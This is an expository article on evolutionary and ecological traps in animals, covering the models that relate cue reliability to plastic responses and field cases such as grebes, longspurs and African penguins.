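# Evolutionary traps and plastic responses to manipulated or novel cues

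## Cues, plastic responses and what counts as a trap

An evolutionary trap occurs when the environment changes and a formerly useful response to something in it now leads to a worse outcome than an available alternative. Sea turtle hatchlings are a standard example. They leave the nest at night and steer by the light of the open horizon, which on an undeveloped beach leads them to the sea. Lamps on beachfront buildings lead them inland instead, where few are likely to survive. Robertson and Hutto (2006) use this case in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* to show how a useful response can become harmful without changing.

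The idea of an evolutionary trap applies to any decision that an animal makes on indirect evidence: where to settle, what to eat, when to migrate, with whom to mate. It interests evolutionary biologists, who want to know how responses come to fit an environment and how they stop fitting it. Conservationists are interested because poor habitat may do more damage if it attracts animals than if it repels them.

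### Why organisms rely on cues

A cue is anything an organism can detect and use to predict a state of the world that it cannot observe directly. Organisms need cues because the outcome of a choice usually comes long after the choice. According to Robertson and Hutto, the features an animal uses to choose, such as the density of trees or the length of a suitor's tail, are at least one step removed from the reason natural selection favoured the choice. For example, dense shrubs benefit a nesting bird only if nests there lose fewer eggs, and the bird cannot know in advance how many eggs its own nest will lose.

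*Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* describes grebes, a family of diving waterbirds, that breed on ponds in eastern Poland where farmers raise carp. The grebes choose a pond in spring, when they cannot observe how much food it will hold in June. Farmers stock some ponds in spring with larvae about 3 millimetres long, which are too small to be worth eating, and others with year-old fish of 110 to 160 millimetres. Adult grebes can eat some of the smaller year-old fish, so those ponds offer more food in early spring. By the end of June, the larvae have grown to 60 or 70 millimetres and there is plenty for chicks to eat. In the other ponds, the fish have grown too large for chicks to swallow and have also reduced the grebes' other prey.

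Migratory birds face the same problem with little time to choose a breeding site. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* lists the cues they may use instead of a long inspection: the structure of the vegetation and how far it has leafed out, the food present on arrival, shelter from predators, and the presence of other birds.

Cue reliability is the probability that the predicted state holds, given that the cue is present. If eight of every ten ponds with catchable fish in April still have food for chicks in June, then the April fish have a reliability of 0.8 as a cue to June food. Because reliability depends on how the cue relates to the world, it can collapse even when the animal and the cue stay the same.

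### Plasticity, reaction norms and fitness

Some organisms respond to a cue by moving to a different pond, and others by growing a different body. Biologists call this general capacity phenotypic plasticity, meaning that one genotype, or set of genes, can produce different bodies or behaviours in different conditions. Learning is one form of it. Researchers often study plasticity in the water flea *Daphnia*, a small freshwater crustacean, because it can clone itself, which lets them raise genetically identical animals in different surroundings. According to *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution*, water fleas detect chemicals that indicate the presence of fish or invertebrate predators, and may respond by growing helmets, small teeth on the neck or longer tail spines.

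A reaction norm is the rule linking each value of a cue to the trait or behaviour it produces. It can be written as *z* = *f*(*c*), where *c* is the cue and *z* the trait. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity in nematode feeding structures* traces the term to Richard Woltereck, who coined it in 1909 while working on water fleas. He plotted relative head height against food level for several pure strains and got a differently shaped curve for each. *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* interprets Woltereck as concluding that the animals inherited the curve itself. This matters for traps because natural selection shaped *f* under some past relation between the cue and the rest of the environment, and the animal keeps applying the old *f* when that relation changes.

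Whether a response is useful or harmful depends on its effect on fitness, an individual's expected contribution to later generations. Researchers usually measure fitness by survival and offspring. The word "expected" separates fitness from luck. *Detecting ecological traps in human‐altered landscapes* (Swicegood, Ellison and colleagues, 2023), a Montana field study of a small grassland bird, the thick-billed longspur, estimated that a nest had a 0.24 chance of surviving until the young left it, and that a successful nest produced 2.9 young on average. Multiplying the two gives about 0.7 young per nest. Any single nest may yield four young or none, but 0.7 is the figure to compare with that of birds that chose differently.

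A predictive adaptive response is a change made early in life that benefits the organism later only if the early cue correctly predicted the later environment. The researchers who proposed the term describe it in *Impaired Perinatal Growth and Longevity* as a shift in development towards a body suited to the environment that the early cues indicate. Meadow voles are a simple example. *Maternal Diet, Behaviour and Offspring Skeletal Health* reports that the amount of daylight a mother sees during pregnancy determines how thick a coat her young will have, which prepares them for the season of their birth.

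In laboratory experiments on a related species, the montane vole, day length during pregnancy changed how pups responded to day length after weaning. *Maternal Photoperiodic Programming* reports that all the pups were kept under 14 hours of light a day after weaning. Pups whose mothers had carried and raised them under 16-hour days slowed their growth, because the shorter days signalled approaching winter. Pups from pregnancies under 8-hour days sped up their growth, because the longer days signalled approaching summer. The experimenters then swapped newborns between mothers kept under long and short days, and found that the pups had acquired this difference in response in the womb. A vole whose early forecast turns out wrong suffers a mismatch, a difference between the environment its traits suit and the one it meets. It is much harder to determine whether human fetuses make forecasts of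 this kind.

### From duck nests to evolutionary traps

Dwernychuk and Boag (1972), in *Ducks nesting in association with gulls*, introduced the phrase "ecological trap" as a question. They spent three years studying ducks that nested among gulls on islands in Miquelon Lake, Alberta. The gulls kept other egg-eating birds away. They also took some duck eggs, but these losses were associated with the researchers' trapping and handling of the ducks. Dwernychuk and Boag estimated that more than 90% of eggs would have hatched without this disturbance. After hatching, however, the ducklings died, mostly in their first week. More ducklings died where more gulls nested nearby, and none survived where the number of gulls approached 500 pairs. A gull colony was therefore a good cue to where eggs would be safe, but a very poor cue to where ducklings would survive.

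Six years later Gates and Gysel applied the idea to songbirds that nested most densely along human-made forest edges, where predators took the most nests. Battin (2004), in *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats*, noted that the concept had appeared only irregularly for more than 30 years and called the evidence "largely anecdotal". Theory was more developed than the evidence by then, and models suggested that under most circumstances a trap in the landscape would drive the local population extinct.

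In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) extended the idea of a trap beyond habitat choice. They used "evolutionary trap" for any behavioural or life-history decision in which a cue is no longer associated with its normal outcome, and kept "ecological trap" for the kind that involves poor choices of habitat. They linked traps to sudden change caused by people, and explained that a trap could lead to extinction if the population falls below a critical size before it has had time to adapt.

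Ecologists still disagree about whether a trap must make a population shrink and whether it must result from recent environmental change. Some reserve the word for preferred habitats bad enough to cause a decline, while Robertson and Hutto insist that a trap is defined by the behaviour of individuals, whatever happens to the population. The individual definition is more useful for comparing very different cases, because it depends only on whether the animal could have done better with another available option. Robertson and Hutto think recent change is the most likely cause of a trap but not a necessary one, because a trap that covers only a small part of the landscape catches too few animals for selection to alter the preference, and so can last a long time.

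Thakur and Peichel (2026), in *How ecology can trap evolution under climate change*, extend the vocabulary of traps from the choices of individuals to the course of evolution. In the mode they call the Decoy, disrupted cues cause a trait to evolve towards a false optimum.

### Three ways a trap forms

Robertson and Hutto define a trap by comparing how attractive a habitat is with how good it is. Attractiveness, *A*, is how likely an animal is to settle in a habitat when it has a choice, and quality, *Q*, is the fitness it can expect there. Habitat X is a trap relative to habitat Y when *Q*(X) < *Q*(Y) but *A*(X) ≥ *A*(Y). Robertson and Hutto call it a severe trap if X is strictly more attractive, and an equal-preference trap if the two are equally attractive.

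A habitat can become more attractive without improving in quality. Suppose a bird judges habitat by shrub density, and a restoration programme plants shrubs in a poor, sparse area until it looks like a good one. The bird can no longer tell the two apart, so the programme has created an equal-preference trap. If the planted shrubs grow denser than in any natural habitat, the bird will prefer the poor area, and the trap is severe.

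Habitat quality can also fall while the habitat's attractiveness stays the same. Robertson and Hutto imagine an insect-eating bird that settles wherever the spring foliage is fresh and green, in a forest where managers have sprayed one part against insects. Both parts are equally green, but only the unsprayed part will have food later in the season. Fletcher and colleagues (2012) describe a less hypothetical case, in which human changes to a habitat alter its predator community and more prey animals die, though the cues they use to select the habitat have not changed. The spraying example produces an equal-preference trap only because the two parts were equally attractive to begin with. If the birds had preferred the sprayed part from the start, they would continue to prefer it, and the trap would be severe.

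Finally, one alteration can both make a cue more attractive and lower the value of what it signals. If the spray also made the leaves glisten, so that they seemed greener than normal, the birds would be drawn to the trees that had lost their insects.

The distinction matters for management. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) argue that managers who want to eliminate a trap must first diagnose the behavioural mechanism behind it. Shading a lamp helps turtles, for example, but changing how a sprayed forest looks would not feed nestlings. Robertson and Hutto expected severe traps to do more harm to a population because they empty good habitat as well as fill bad habitat. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, got a compatible result from a model of local populations linked by dispersal, in which traps did the most damage when they made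 up a large share of the habitat, greatly reduced fitness and strongly attracted animals.

Some evidence on the severity of evolutionary traps comes from traps set on purpose. Robertson and colleagues (2017) proposed using them against pests. Faunalytics' *Managing Wildlife Through ‘Evolutionary Traps’* summarises a later review of 594 papers on the practice. The reviewers found clear evidence of traps in use in 44 papers and could analyse data from 27. The traps reduced target populations by moderate to large amounts, and the effect was bigger where animals strongly preferred the bad option. Traps that used a new resource or an altered cue worked better than those that used other mechanisms. Pest controllers choose the strongest cues they can, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to the effects of accidental traps.

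### What it takes to prove one

Robertson and Hutto set three criteria for a trap. Individuals must prefer one habitat to another or like both equally. Some reasonable measure of fitness must differ between the habitats. Fitness must also be lower in the preferred habitat, or in one of two equally liked habitats, than in another available habitat.

Preference is the hard part of a trap to demonstrate, and many researchers have inferred it from density, reasoning that animals crowd into the places they like best. This inference fails whenever some animals can exclude others. Suppose two meadows are the same size, but one is good and the other poor. Ten dominant pairs of birds divide the good meadow among themselves and chase forty younger pairs into the poor one. Density is four times higher in the poor meadow, and nests there fail more often, so the data look just like a trap. But all fifty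 pairs would have taken the good meadow if they could. Robertson and Hutto define preference as the likelihood that an animal chooses an option when others are also available, which cannot be determined by counting the animals in each place.

Robertson and Hutto suggest several better measures of habitat preference. Migrants choose afresh each spring, so the habitat that fills first is probably the one they prefer. Dominant individuals should hold more than their share of it, and territory owners should return to it year after year. Numbers there should also stay fairly steady, while numbers in poorer habitat rise and fall with the total population. Each of these signs could have another explanation (older birds may simply arrive earlier and go elsewhere, for instance), so Robertson and Hutto recommend combining several of them and running choice experiments where feasible. Laboratory experiments,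 however, leave out competitors and much else that an animal would face outdoors.

Even when a loss has been demonstrated, Robertson and Hutto warn against inferring a long-term decline from one bad measure at one stage of life. A nest site that does badly this year may do well over a decade, and a bird that loses some eggs in a habitat may have a better chance of surviving there.

### Mismatch, sinks and perceptual traps

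Mismatch is a broader notion than an evolutionary trap, which requires a response to a cue and a better alternative that the organism could have had. ProSocial World (2024) describes the classic case of mismatch as one in which adaptations that helped survival and reproduction in an earlier environment become relatively maladaptive in a changed one. This can happen without any choice or cue. For example, a cold-water fish in a lake that has warmed is mismatched, but it is not in an evolutionary trap if there is no cooler water within reach.

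Traps are also easy to confuse with sinks. A sink is a habitat where deaths outnumber births, so its population persists only because animals keep arriving from better habitats, called sources. In standard source-sink models, animals judge habitat quality correctly and settle in the sink because the good habitat is full. In a trap, they settle in the bad habitat while there is still room in the good one. The two can look the same in a single summer's count of birds and nests, but the order in which animals settle the habitats distinguishes them. Swicegood and colleagues explained that if the longspurs they studied moved into crop fields only after the native prairie had filled up, and then bred poorly, the fields would be an overflow area and not a trap.

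Animals can also make the opposite error and avoid good habitat. Gilroy and Sutherland drew attention to such undervalued habitats in 2007, and in 2010 Patten and Kelly gave the name "perceptual trap" to the situation in which animals, after a cue changes, avoid a habitat where they would do well. Their main example was the lesser prairie-chicken, a grouse of the North American grasslands. Ranchers treat shinnery oak with herbicide to grow more grass for cattle, and hens avoid the treated land, which has less shrub cover. The hens that did nest there laid clutches of similar size and succeeded about as often as hens elsewhere. Because they did no better there, avoiding treated land does the birds little harm until untreated land runs short.

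*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes the same two opposite errors in other decisions. Animals may eat toxic food or pass up good food, and may ignore a dangerous new predator or flee from something harmless. Papers do not always use the names for these traps in the same way. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young reef fish settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species are there. The paper calls this a potential perceptual trap, but if dead coral is the worse habitat, the right term is "ecological trap" because the fish are accepting a bad habitat.

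### How much evidence there is

Robertson and Hutto searched the literature from 1969 to 2005 and found 45 papers that claimed evidence of an ecological trap or that other authors had cited as showing one. Only eight measured preference in a reasonable way. Eighteen relied on density, and five measured predation on artificial nests, which involve no nesting bird and so no preference. Most of the papers estimated fitness in some form, but only one covered both adult survival and reproduction.

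Five of the 45 studies met all three criteria. Neither of the founding studies did, because Dwernychuk and Boag did not measure the ducks' preferences, and Gates and Gysel measured only density. Robertson and Hutto acknowledge that many of the researchers did not set out to test for a trap. The low number therefore reflects how others cited the studies more than how well the researchers did them.

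Robertson and Hutto rated the evidence strong in the three studies with replicated plots or trials. One concerned mayflies drawn to asphalt, another dragonflies drawn to crude oil, and the third indigo buntings, small songbirds that favour forest edges. Weldon and Haddad cut experimental clearings of different shapes and found that those with more edge attracted older males, which were more likely to return to the same site each year. Birds in those clearings raised fewer young, presumably because nest predators also favour edges. The other two studies lacked replication. Blackcaps settled first in a plantation of exotic black locust but lost more nests there than in natural floodplain forest, so the plantation was a severe trap. Chestnut-collared longspurs arrived at the same time in native grassland and in stands of an introduced plant, but in the introduced plant predators took more nests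 and chicks grew more slowly, so it was an equal-preference trap. The five cases cover all three mechanisms. Robertson and Hutto could not say whether traps were rare or only hard to detect.

Later reviews have only partly answered that question. Hale and Swearer (2016), in *Ecological traps*, observed that field studies still concentrated on behaviour in a few neighbouring patches, although managers need to know about whole populations. Stinson and Pejchar (2017) reviewed how birds fare among introduced plants and found evidence of traps in 16 articles, 39% of those that looked for traps. That rate is far higher than five in 45, but it comes from a different kind of count, in a setting where researchers had reason to suspect problems. Swearer, Morris and colleagues report in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems* that hardly anyone has studied traps in the sea. Robertson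 and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, call traps "increasingly common". They may well be right, given how fast people are altering habitats, but none of these reviews measures a trend.

The newest count, a meta-analysis titled *What do we know (and need to know)* (2021), covers only cities. It pooled 646 effect sizes from 38 papers on 29 animal species, most of them birds, in 47 urban areas. Urban habitats were more often safe sites than traps. Many species preferred the more built-up places and bred or survived there as well as elsewhere, or better. But the species in such a sample tend to be the ones that cope with cities. Results also varied widely between studies, and part of the variation was associated with how researchers measured preference and fitness.

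Crop fields in Montana turned out not to be a trap for longspurs, though there was good reason to suspect one. These birds like short, sparse vegetation, of the kind that fire, bison and locusts once left behind, and stubble fields look much the same in April. Tractors, herbicide and fast-growing wheat come later, so Swicegood and colleagues expected a trap. In 2020 and 2021 they compared crop fields with native prairie, using sound recorders to log when singing males arrived and following 222 nests. Males settled in both habitats at about the same time, though 24 recorders may have been too few to detect a small difference. Under Robertson and Hutto's criteria, the crop fields could still have been an equal-preference trap, but breeding success ruled that out. Nests in the crops survived about as often as nests on the prairie and produced about as many young.

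## When it pays to respond to a cue

No cue is always right, so an animal that follows one will sometimes be worse off for it. Whether it should follow the cue anyway depends on how often the cue is right and how much a correct response benefits the animal compared with how much a mistaken one harms it.

### A threshold for reliability

Suppose a cue has reliability *r*. An animal that responds gains *B* units of fitness if the predicted state holds and loses *C* units if it does not. An animal that ignores the cue neither gains nor loses. The average payoff from responding is

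*rB* − (1 − *r*)*C*

and this is greater than zero when

*r* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

For example, a bird might gain 1 unit by settling in a good patch and lose 3 by settling in a bad one. The threshold reliability is then 0.75. If the cue has a reliability of 0.9, the bird averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 per response. If reliability drops to 0.6, the bird averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The cue is still right more often than not, but following it has become an evolutionary trap, because a bird that ignored it would lose nothing.

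The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two payoffs. If a correct response gains 3 and a mistake loses 1, the threshold is 0.25, so the bird should follow even a cue that is right only 30% of the time.

A cue can also be fairly reliable and still be useless. Suppose 80% of patches are good, and a bird should settle wherever the chance of a good patch is above 75%. It should then settle in any patch it comes across. A cue whose presence raises that chance to 85%, and whose absence lowers it to 77%, would not change any of the bird's decisions. *The fitness value of information*, a mathematical analysis, concludes that such a cue adds nothing to a population's growth. Dunlap and Stephens's "flag model", described in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, leads to the related conclusion that animals should use cues mainly when the cues are reliable and the best action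 would otherwise be uncertain. For instance, animals that evolved on islands without predators did not need cues to danger and often ignore them.

### What fakes do to a cue

Reliability can fall because something else starts to produce the cue. Suppose a share *m* of the cues an animal meets is fake, and every fake leads to the bad outcome. Reliability then falls from *r* to *r*(1 − *m*). With *r* = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.75, responding has a net benefit as long as 0.9(1 − *m*) > 0.75, so the benefit disappears once one cue in six is fake. If one cue in three is fake, reliability is 0.6, and the animal loses an average of 0.6 units per response.

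The proportion of fakes at which an animal should stop responding depends on how far the cue's reliability originally exceeded the threshold. If *r* was 0.8 instead of 0.9, the animal should stop once one cue in sixteen is fake. But if a mistake does only a third as much harm as a correct response does good, an animal should keep responding to a cue with *r* = 0.9 until 72% of the cues are fake. Below the limit, each fake still harms the animal that responds to it, but an animal that cannot tell fakes from genuine cues does better to keep responding than to stop.

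These sums assume that animals respond equally to fakes and genuine cues. They may not, because some fakes are supernormal stimuli, artificial or exaggerated cues that trigger a stronger response than the natural one. If there is one fake for every ten genuine cues, but animals respond to fakes twice as readily, one response in six is to a fake.

### Signal detection theory

The threshold rule treats a cue as either present or absent, but most cues vary in strength. A loud rustle in the grass, for example, is more likely than a faint one to come from a predator. Signal detection theory deals with decisions based on such cues. If a predator is there, fleeing is a hit and staying put is a miss, or false negative. If there is no predator, fleeing is a false alarm, or false positive, and staying put is a correct rejection.

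How often each outcome occurs depends on discriminability, which is how well the animal can tell the two situations apart, and on the criterion, which is how strong a signal must be before the animal responds. Suppose the strength of rustles follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 when the grass is safe and 2 when it hides a predator. An animal that flees from any rustle stronger than 1 will flee from 84% of predators and 16% of harmless rustles. If it lowers its criterion to 0, it will flee from 98% of predators but also from 50% of harmless rustles. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the animal can reduce both at once only by discriminating better.

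Researchers can estimate both quantities from behaviour alone. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* gives the formulas:

discriminability = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false alarm rate)

criterion = −[*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false alarm rate)]/2

Here *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and the criterion is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. In the example, both animals have a discriminability of 2, but the first has a criterion of 0 and the second a criterion of −1. The formulas therefore show whether an animal that makes many false alarms is bad at telling the situations apart or merely quick to flee.

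The best place for the criterion depends on the payoffs and on how common predators are. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, use the standard equation for it. If *p* is the chance that a predator is present, *B* the benefit of fleeing from a real predator and *C* the cost of fleeing from nothing, the animal should start to flee at the signal strength where

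(likelihood of the signal if dangerous)/(likelihood if safe) = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*C*/*B*).

This is the threshold rule again. At that signal strength, the probability of a predator is exactly *C*/(*B* + *C*).

When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the best strategy under the equation looks like chronic overreaction. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, imagines someone who hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and failing to run from a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse compares this to a smoke detector, whose owner tolerates false alarms from burnt toast to be sure of being warned of a real fire. He uses the comparison to explain why the body's defences, such as panic, vomiting and cough, so often seem excessive.

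The table applies the equation to the rustling grass, assuming a predator is present one time in ten. The last row uses Nesse's calorie figures, which make a miss 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best criterion (signal strength) | Predators fled from | Safe occasions fled from | Share of flights that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.1 | 46% | 2% | 26% |
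| 9 times | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 63% |
| 99 times | −0.2 | 99% | 58% | 84% |

Nesse's figure of 99% false alarms holds only for noises that just reach the threshold for responding. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the share of false alarms among all responses is lower, and it depends on how common lions are and how distinctive they sound. Nesse is still right that an animal can be wrong most of the times it responds and yet be following the best available rule, a prediction that biologists have tested on wild red squirrels. A high error rate is therefore poor evidence of a trap unless researchers also know how much the errors reduce fitness.

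The losses from each kind of error also affect how much an animal should invest in better senses. In the model in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, the best criterion for responding depends on the difference between these losses, while the best investment in discrimination depends on their sum. If both errors cause large losses, an animal gains little from a bias toward or against responding and a great deal from discriminating better.

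### Harmless strangers and dangerous ones

Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih wanted to predict how animals respond to species they have never met. In their model, a prey animal has between one and ten units of energy. In each period it can hide, which uses up a unit, or forage, which gains one. At ten units it produces an offspring, which uses six units, and at zero it dies. Predators are present in a tenth of periods and kill any animal that is foraging. An animal down to its last unit must forage whatever it hears. As its reserves rise, it should hide in response to weaker predator cues, because it has more to lose and can survive a missed meal.

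They then added a harmless newcomer that gives a false predator cue, such as a tourist, while the prey kept their old criteria for responding. When newcomers turned up in 22.5% of situations, the expected number of offspring fell by about 75%. The newcomers never attacked the prey, and no prey starved. But prey that had hidden from them ran low on energy and then had to forage when real predators were about. Reproduction suffered more than survival because the prey rarely built up enough reserves to breed. If the newcomers' arrival also halved the number of predators, then over a range of encounter rates prey lived longer than before but left fewer offspring. Researchers who measured only survival in the field would conclude that the prey were better off.

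Even after the prey had evolved the best possible criteria for the new conditions, they produced over 60% fewer offspring than before the newcomers came. So at most a fifth of the original loss came from following an outdated rule. Only that part is strictly a trap, because the prey had no better alternative for the rest. Most of the loss came from missing information, because predators and harmless animals now looked alike. Trimmer and colleagues conclude that learning helps mainly if it teaches prey to tell the two apart, though animals often lack the experiences needed to learn this. They cite hoatzins, a South American bird, as a possible case of partial adjustment. Tourism reduced the survival of chicks and the weight of juveniles, but older birds in heavily visited areas let people come closer before flying off.

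*Prey Responses to Exotic Predators* (Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih, 2019) applied the same approach to dangerous newcomers. As expected, prey responded poorly to predators that did not resemble familiar ones. A history with many or varied native predators could protect prey, but under some conditions it made them more vulnerable. In both models, prey that had evolved where danger was easy to recognise could be the worst affected by a newcomer, because a sharp distinction between safe and dangerous helps an animal only while it classifies newcomers correctly.

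*Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* supports the idea that past danger makes animals wary of new predators. Zebrafish that had lived with frequent alarm cues in their water reacted fearfully to the smell of an unfamiliar predator, while those from plain water did not. This fits the basic equation, in which a higher *p* lowers the criterion.

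But the basic equation covers a single decision, and most animals decide repeatedly. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) showed that this can reverse the prediction that prey should flee more readily when danger is more likely. An animal that flees loses energy and must make it up later. If predators are just as common then, fleeing has only postponed the risk, so the animal should not flee at every rustle. In their model, raising the chance of danger from 5% to 20% made the best-adapted prey less ready to flee. When they added a constant risk of death from other causes, prey became warier as predators went from rare to fairly common, and bolder again when predators were very common. If danger comes and goes, prey do better to hide until it passes. They point to an experiment in which cichlid fish from high-risk backgrounds responded less strongly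 to alarm cues. This need not conflict with the zebrafish result, because the cichlids were responding to a familiar kind of cue and the zebrafish to an unfamiliar smell. But the number of predators alone is not enough to predict an animal's criterion.

### How past reliability shapes plasticity and learning

These models assume that evolution has fitted the animal's rule to the reliability of its cues, and several experiments have tested whether it does. Dunlap and Stephens paired a bad taste with either a colour or an odour over dozens of generations of fruit flies. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of early learning, reports that the reliability of these pairings affected what the flies evolved to learn.

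Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, ran a similar test on physical traits instead of behaviour. They grew 32 lines of a salt-tolerant alga for about 500 generations and changed the salinity twice a week. Every line had the same average salinity and amount of variation by design, but the lines differed in how well one salinity predicted the next. By the end, cells from less predictable conditions had evolved to change less in size and content between low and high salinity, mostly in the phases when the populations were growing slowly. *Experimental evolution of environmental tolerance, acclimation, and physiological plasticity* followed 25 populations of the same species for over 200 generations, measured population growth instead, and found a weak but statistically significant effect of predictability. The theory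 seems right about the direction of the change, but the size of the effect varies with the trait.

Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025), in *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, modelled an organism that must work out whether it was born in a safe or a dangerous place. The place stays the same for life. In each period of its development, the organism receives a cue and then builds a little towards one of two body types, undoes earlier building, or waits. It starts with a prior probability for each kind of place, based on its ancestors' history, and updates this with every cue. Walasek and colleagues define cue reliability as the chance of receiving the correct cue in a given place. The chance that the place is as the cue indicates also depends on the prior. Suppose 90% of places are safe and the organism receives a cue to danger. If cues are correct 55%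 of the time, the probability of danger rises only from 10% to 12%. It rises to 25% if they are correct 75% of the time, and to 68% if they are correct 95% of the time.

This explains much of what the model found. With a strong prior and weak cues, the best organisms ignored the cues and built the body that suited the more common place. With highly reliable cues, they followed the cues and seldom had to undo any development. Where the prior was informative, organisms undid development most often at the middle reliability of 75%, because cues were good enough to act on but often turned out to be wrong. Being able to undo development raised fitness modestly. The gain was greater where a few wrong steps lowered fitness more than a few right steps raised it. Many organisms there finished development with no specialisation, showing the same caution that a large *C* produces in the threshold rule.

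Organisms in the model develop as if they know the prior and the reliability of the cues. Walasek and colleagues say this is reasonable if both have stayed constant over many generations.

Reliable cues also have a hidden long-term drawback, according to an experiment on seed beetles. Females of *Callosobruchus maculatus* lay their eggs on beans and prefer beans without eggs, because larvae in a crowded bean often die. In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025) released females into a dish where they had to pass beans carrying a competitor's eggs to reach a patch of clean ones. Each female made five ten-minute runs. Shortly before each run, some females received clean beans, which correctly indicated that clean beans were available. Others received beans with more than ten eggs each, a misleading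 cue that made the infested beans in the dish look good by comparison. A third group received no beans.

Among 660 females, those with the reliable cue found the clean patch sooner, improved faster from run to run and laid a larger share of their eggs there. Caddy and colleagues then compared inbred beetles, in which harmful recessive gene variants take effect, with outbred beetles, in which healthy copies mask them. They estimated from where females laid and how well larvae survived that the harmful variants reduced fitness by 48% with the reliable cue, 60% with the misleading one and 64% with none. The difference between the reliable cue and no cue was significant, but the difference between the reliable and misleading cues fell just short of significance.

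Good information partly protected beetles with poor genes. Inbred females were slower to find the clean beans at first, but by the last run they had learned to do as well as the others. In a model, this protection would let harmful variants build up over many generations. If the cue then failed, a population that had long relied on it would be in worse shape, even apart from the mistakes it would make. Caddy and colleagues think they probably overestimated this harm, because they compared perfect information with none.

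### When the environment becomes less predictable

*Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments* (Ashander, Chevin and Baskett, 2016) examines whether plasticity can save a population from a sudden environmental change. Evolutionary rescue occurs when a shrinking population adapts quickly enough to avoid extinction. In the model, the reaction norm is a straight line, *z* = *a* + *bc*, so the slope *b* measures how strongly the trait *z* responds to the cue *c*. The cue is the environment during development, and selection acts a little later, when the environment may differ. Predictability, *ρ*, is the correlation between the environment at development and the environment at selection.

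If the best trait value moves one unit for each unit of change in the environment, and the environment has a variance of 1, the average squared mismatch between the trait and its optimum is

1 + *b*² − 2*bρ*

leaving aside the slower tracking that genetic change provides. The mismatch is smallest when *b* = *ρ*, so the ideal response is exactly as strong as the cue is predictive. With *ρ* and *b* both at 0.7, the mismatch is 0.51, about half of what an organism with no plasticity would suffer. If predictability drops to 0.3 while the slope stays at 0.7, the mismatch is 1.07, which is slightly worse than not responding at all. In general, plasticity does harm once the slope is more than twice the predictability.

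A sudden shift in average conditions can make this worse. The most plastic individuals come closest to the new optimum, so selection favours steeper slopes just when the cue may have become less reliable. In one of Ashander and colleagues' examples, predictability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but the slope, calculated from their formula, reaches about 0.94 by the end of the first, rapid phase of adaptation. The population is then well adapted on average but overshoots with every fluctuation. The extra plasticity often made the growth lost to such fluctuations more than four times greater. Below a critical level of predictability, which depends on the size of the shift and on how much plasticity varies genetically, the population keeps shrinking even though its average trait is right.

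Plasticity still helped in many of the simulations by Ashander and colleagues. Each population started with 10,000 individuals and counted as effectively extinct if it fell below 100. Populations from an environment with a predictability of 0.3 had evolved weak responses, and their short-term extinction risk was over 75% when plasticity had little genetic variation. The risk was under 5% for populations from an environment with a predictability of 0.7, provided the new environment was also highly predictable. Strong plasticity therefore gets a population through the initial shock, but becomes a burden if the cues stay unreliable afterwards. The researchers suggest that unreliable local cues might also protect a region from invading species.

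The model assumes that the new environment exposes genetic variation that was previously hidden, but reviews find that stressful environments reduce such variation about as often as they increase it. It also assumes that the environment sets the trait only once, during development, a simplification that *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* finds in most models of this kind. An organism that could revise its response would presumably suffer less from a misleading early cue.

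A simulation of a real plant gave a more favourable result. *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* models how a leaf trait in the wildflower *Ipomopsis aggregata* and its hybrids responds to the date of snowmelt. The hybrid population always died out without plasticity, but had a 60% chance of rescue with it, even when snowmelt varied unpredictably from year to year. A few favourable years near the start could bring recovery much sooner. In the *I. aggregata* population, plasticity shifted the leaf trait in the right direction, but too slowly to save the population.

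## African penguins that search where the fish used to be

African penguins breed only in South Africa and Namibia and feed mainly on sardines and anchovies. A young penguin going to sea for the first time has thousands of square kilometres to search, and it heads for the kind of water that used to hold these fish. This water still attracts penguins as much as before, but most of the fish have gone. Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues presented the penguins as the first evidence that a collapse in fish stocks can create an ecological trap at sea (*Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap*, 2017).

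### Why cool, green water used to mean fish

The penguins live in the Benguela, a region of the south-east Atlantic where cold, nutrient-rich water rises to the surface. The nutrients feed phytoplankton, microscopic drifting organisms that colour the water green with chlorophyll. Phytoplankton and the tiny animals that graze on them, called zooplankton, attract sardines and anchovies. Cool water with plenty of chlorophyll was therefore a reliable cue that fish were nearby.

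Penguins may find such water by smell. Grazing zooplankton cause the release of dimethyl sulphide, a gas that attracts penguins at sea. Sherley and colleagues suggest this gas may be the key cue, but they did not test this idea.

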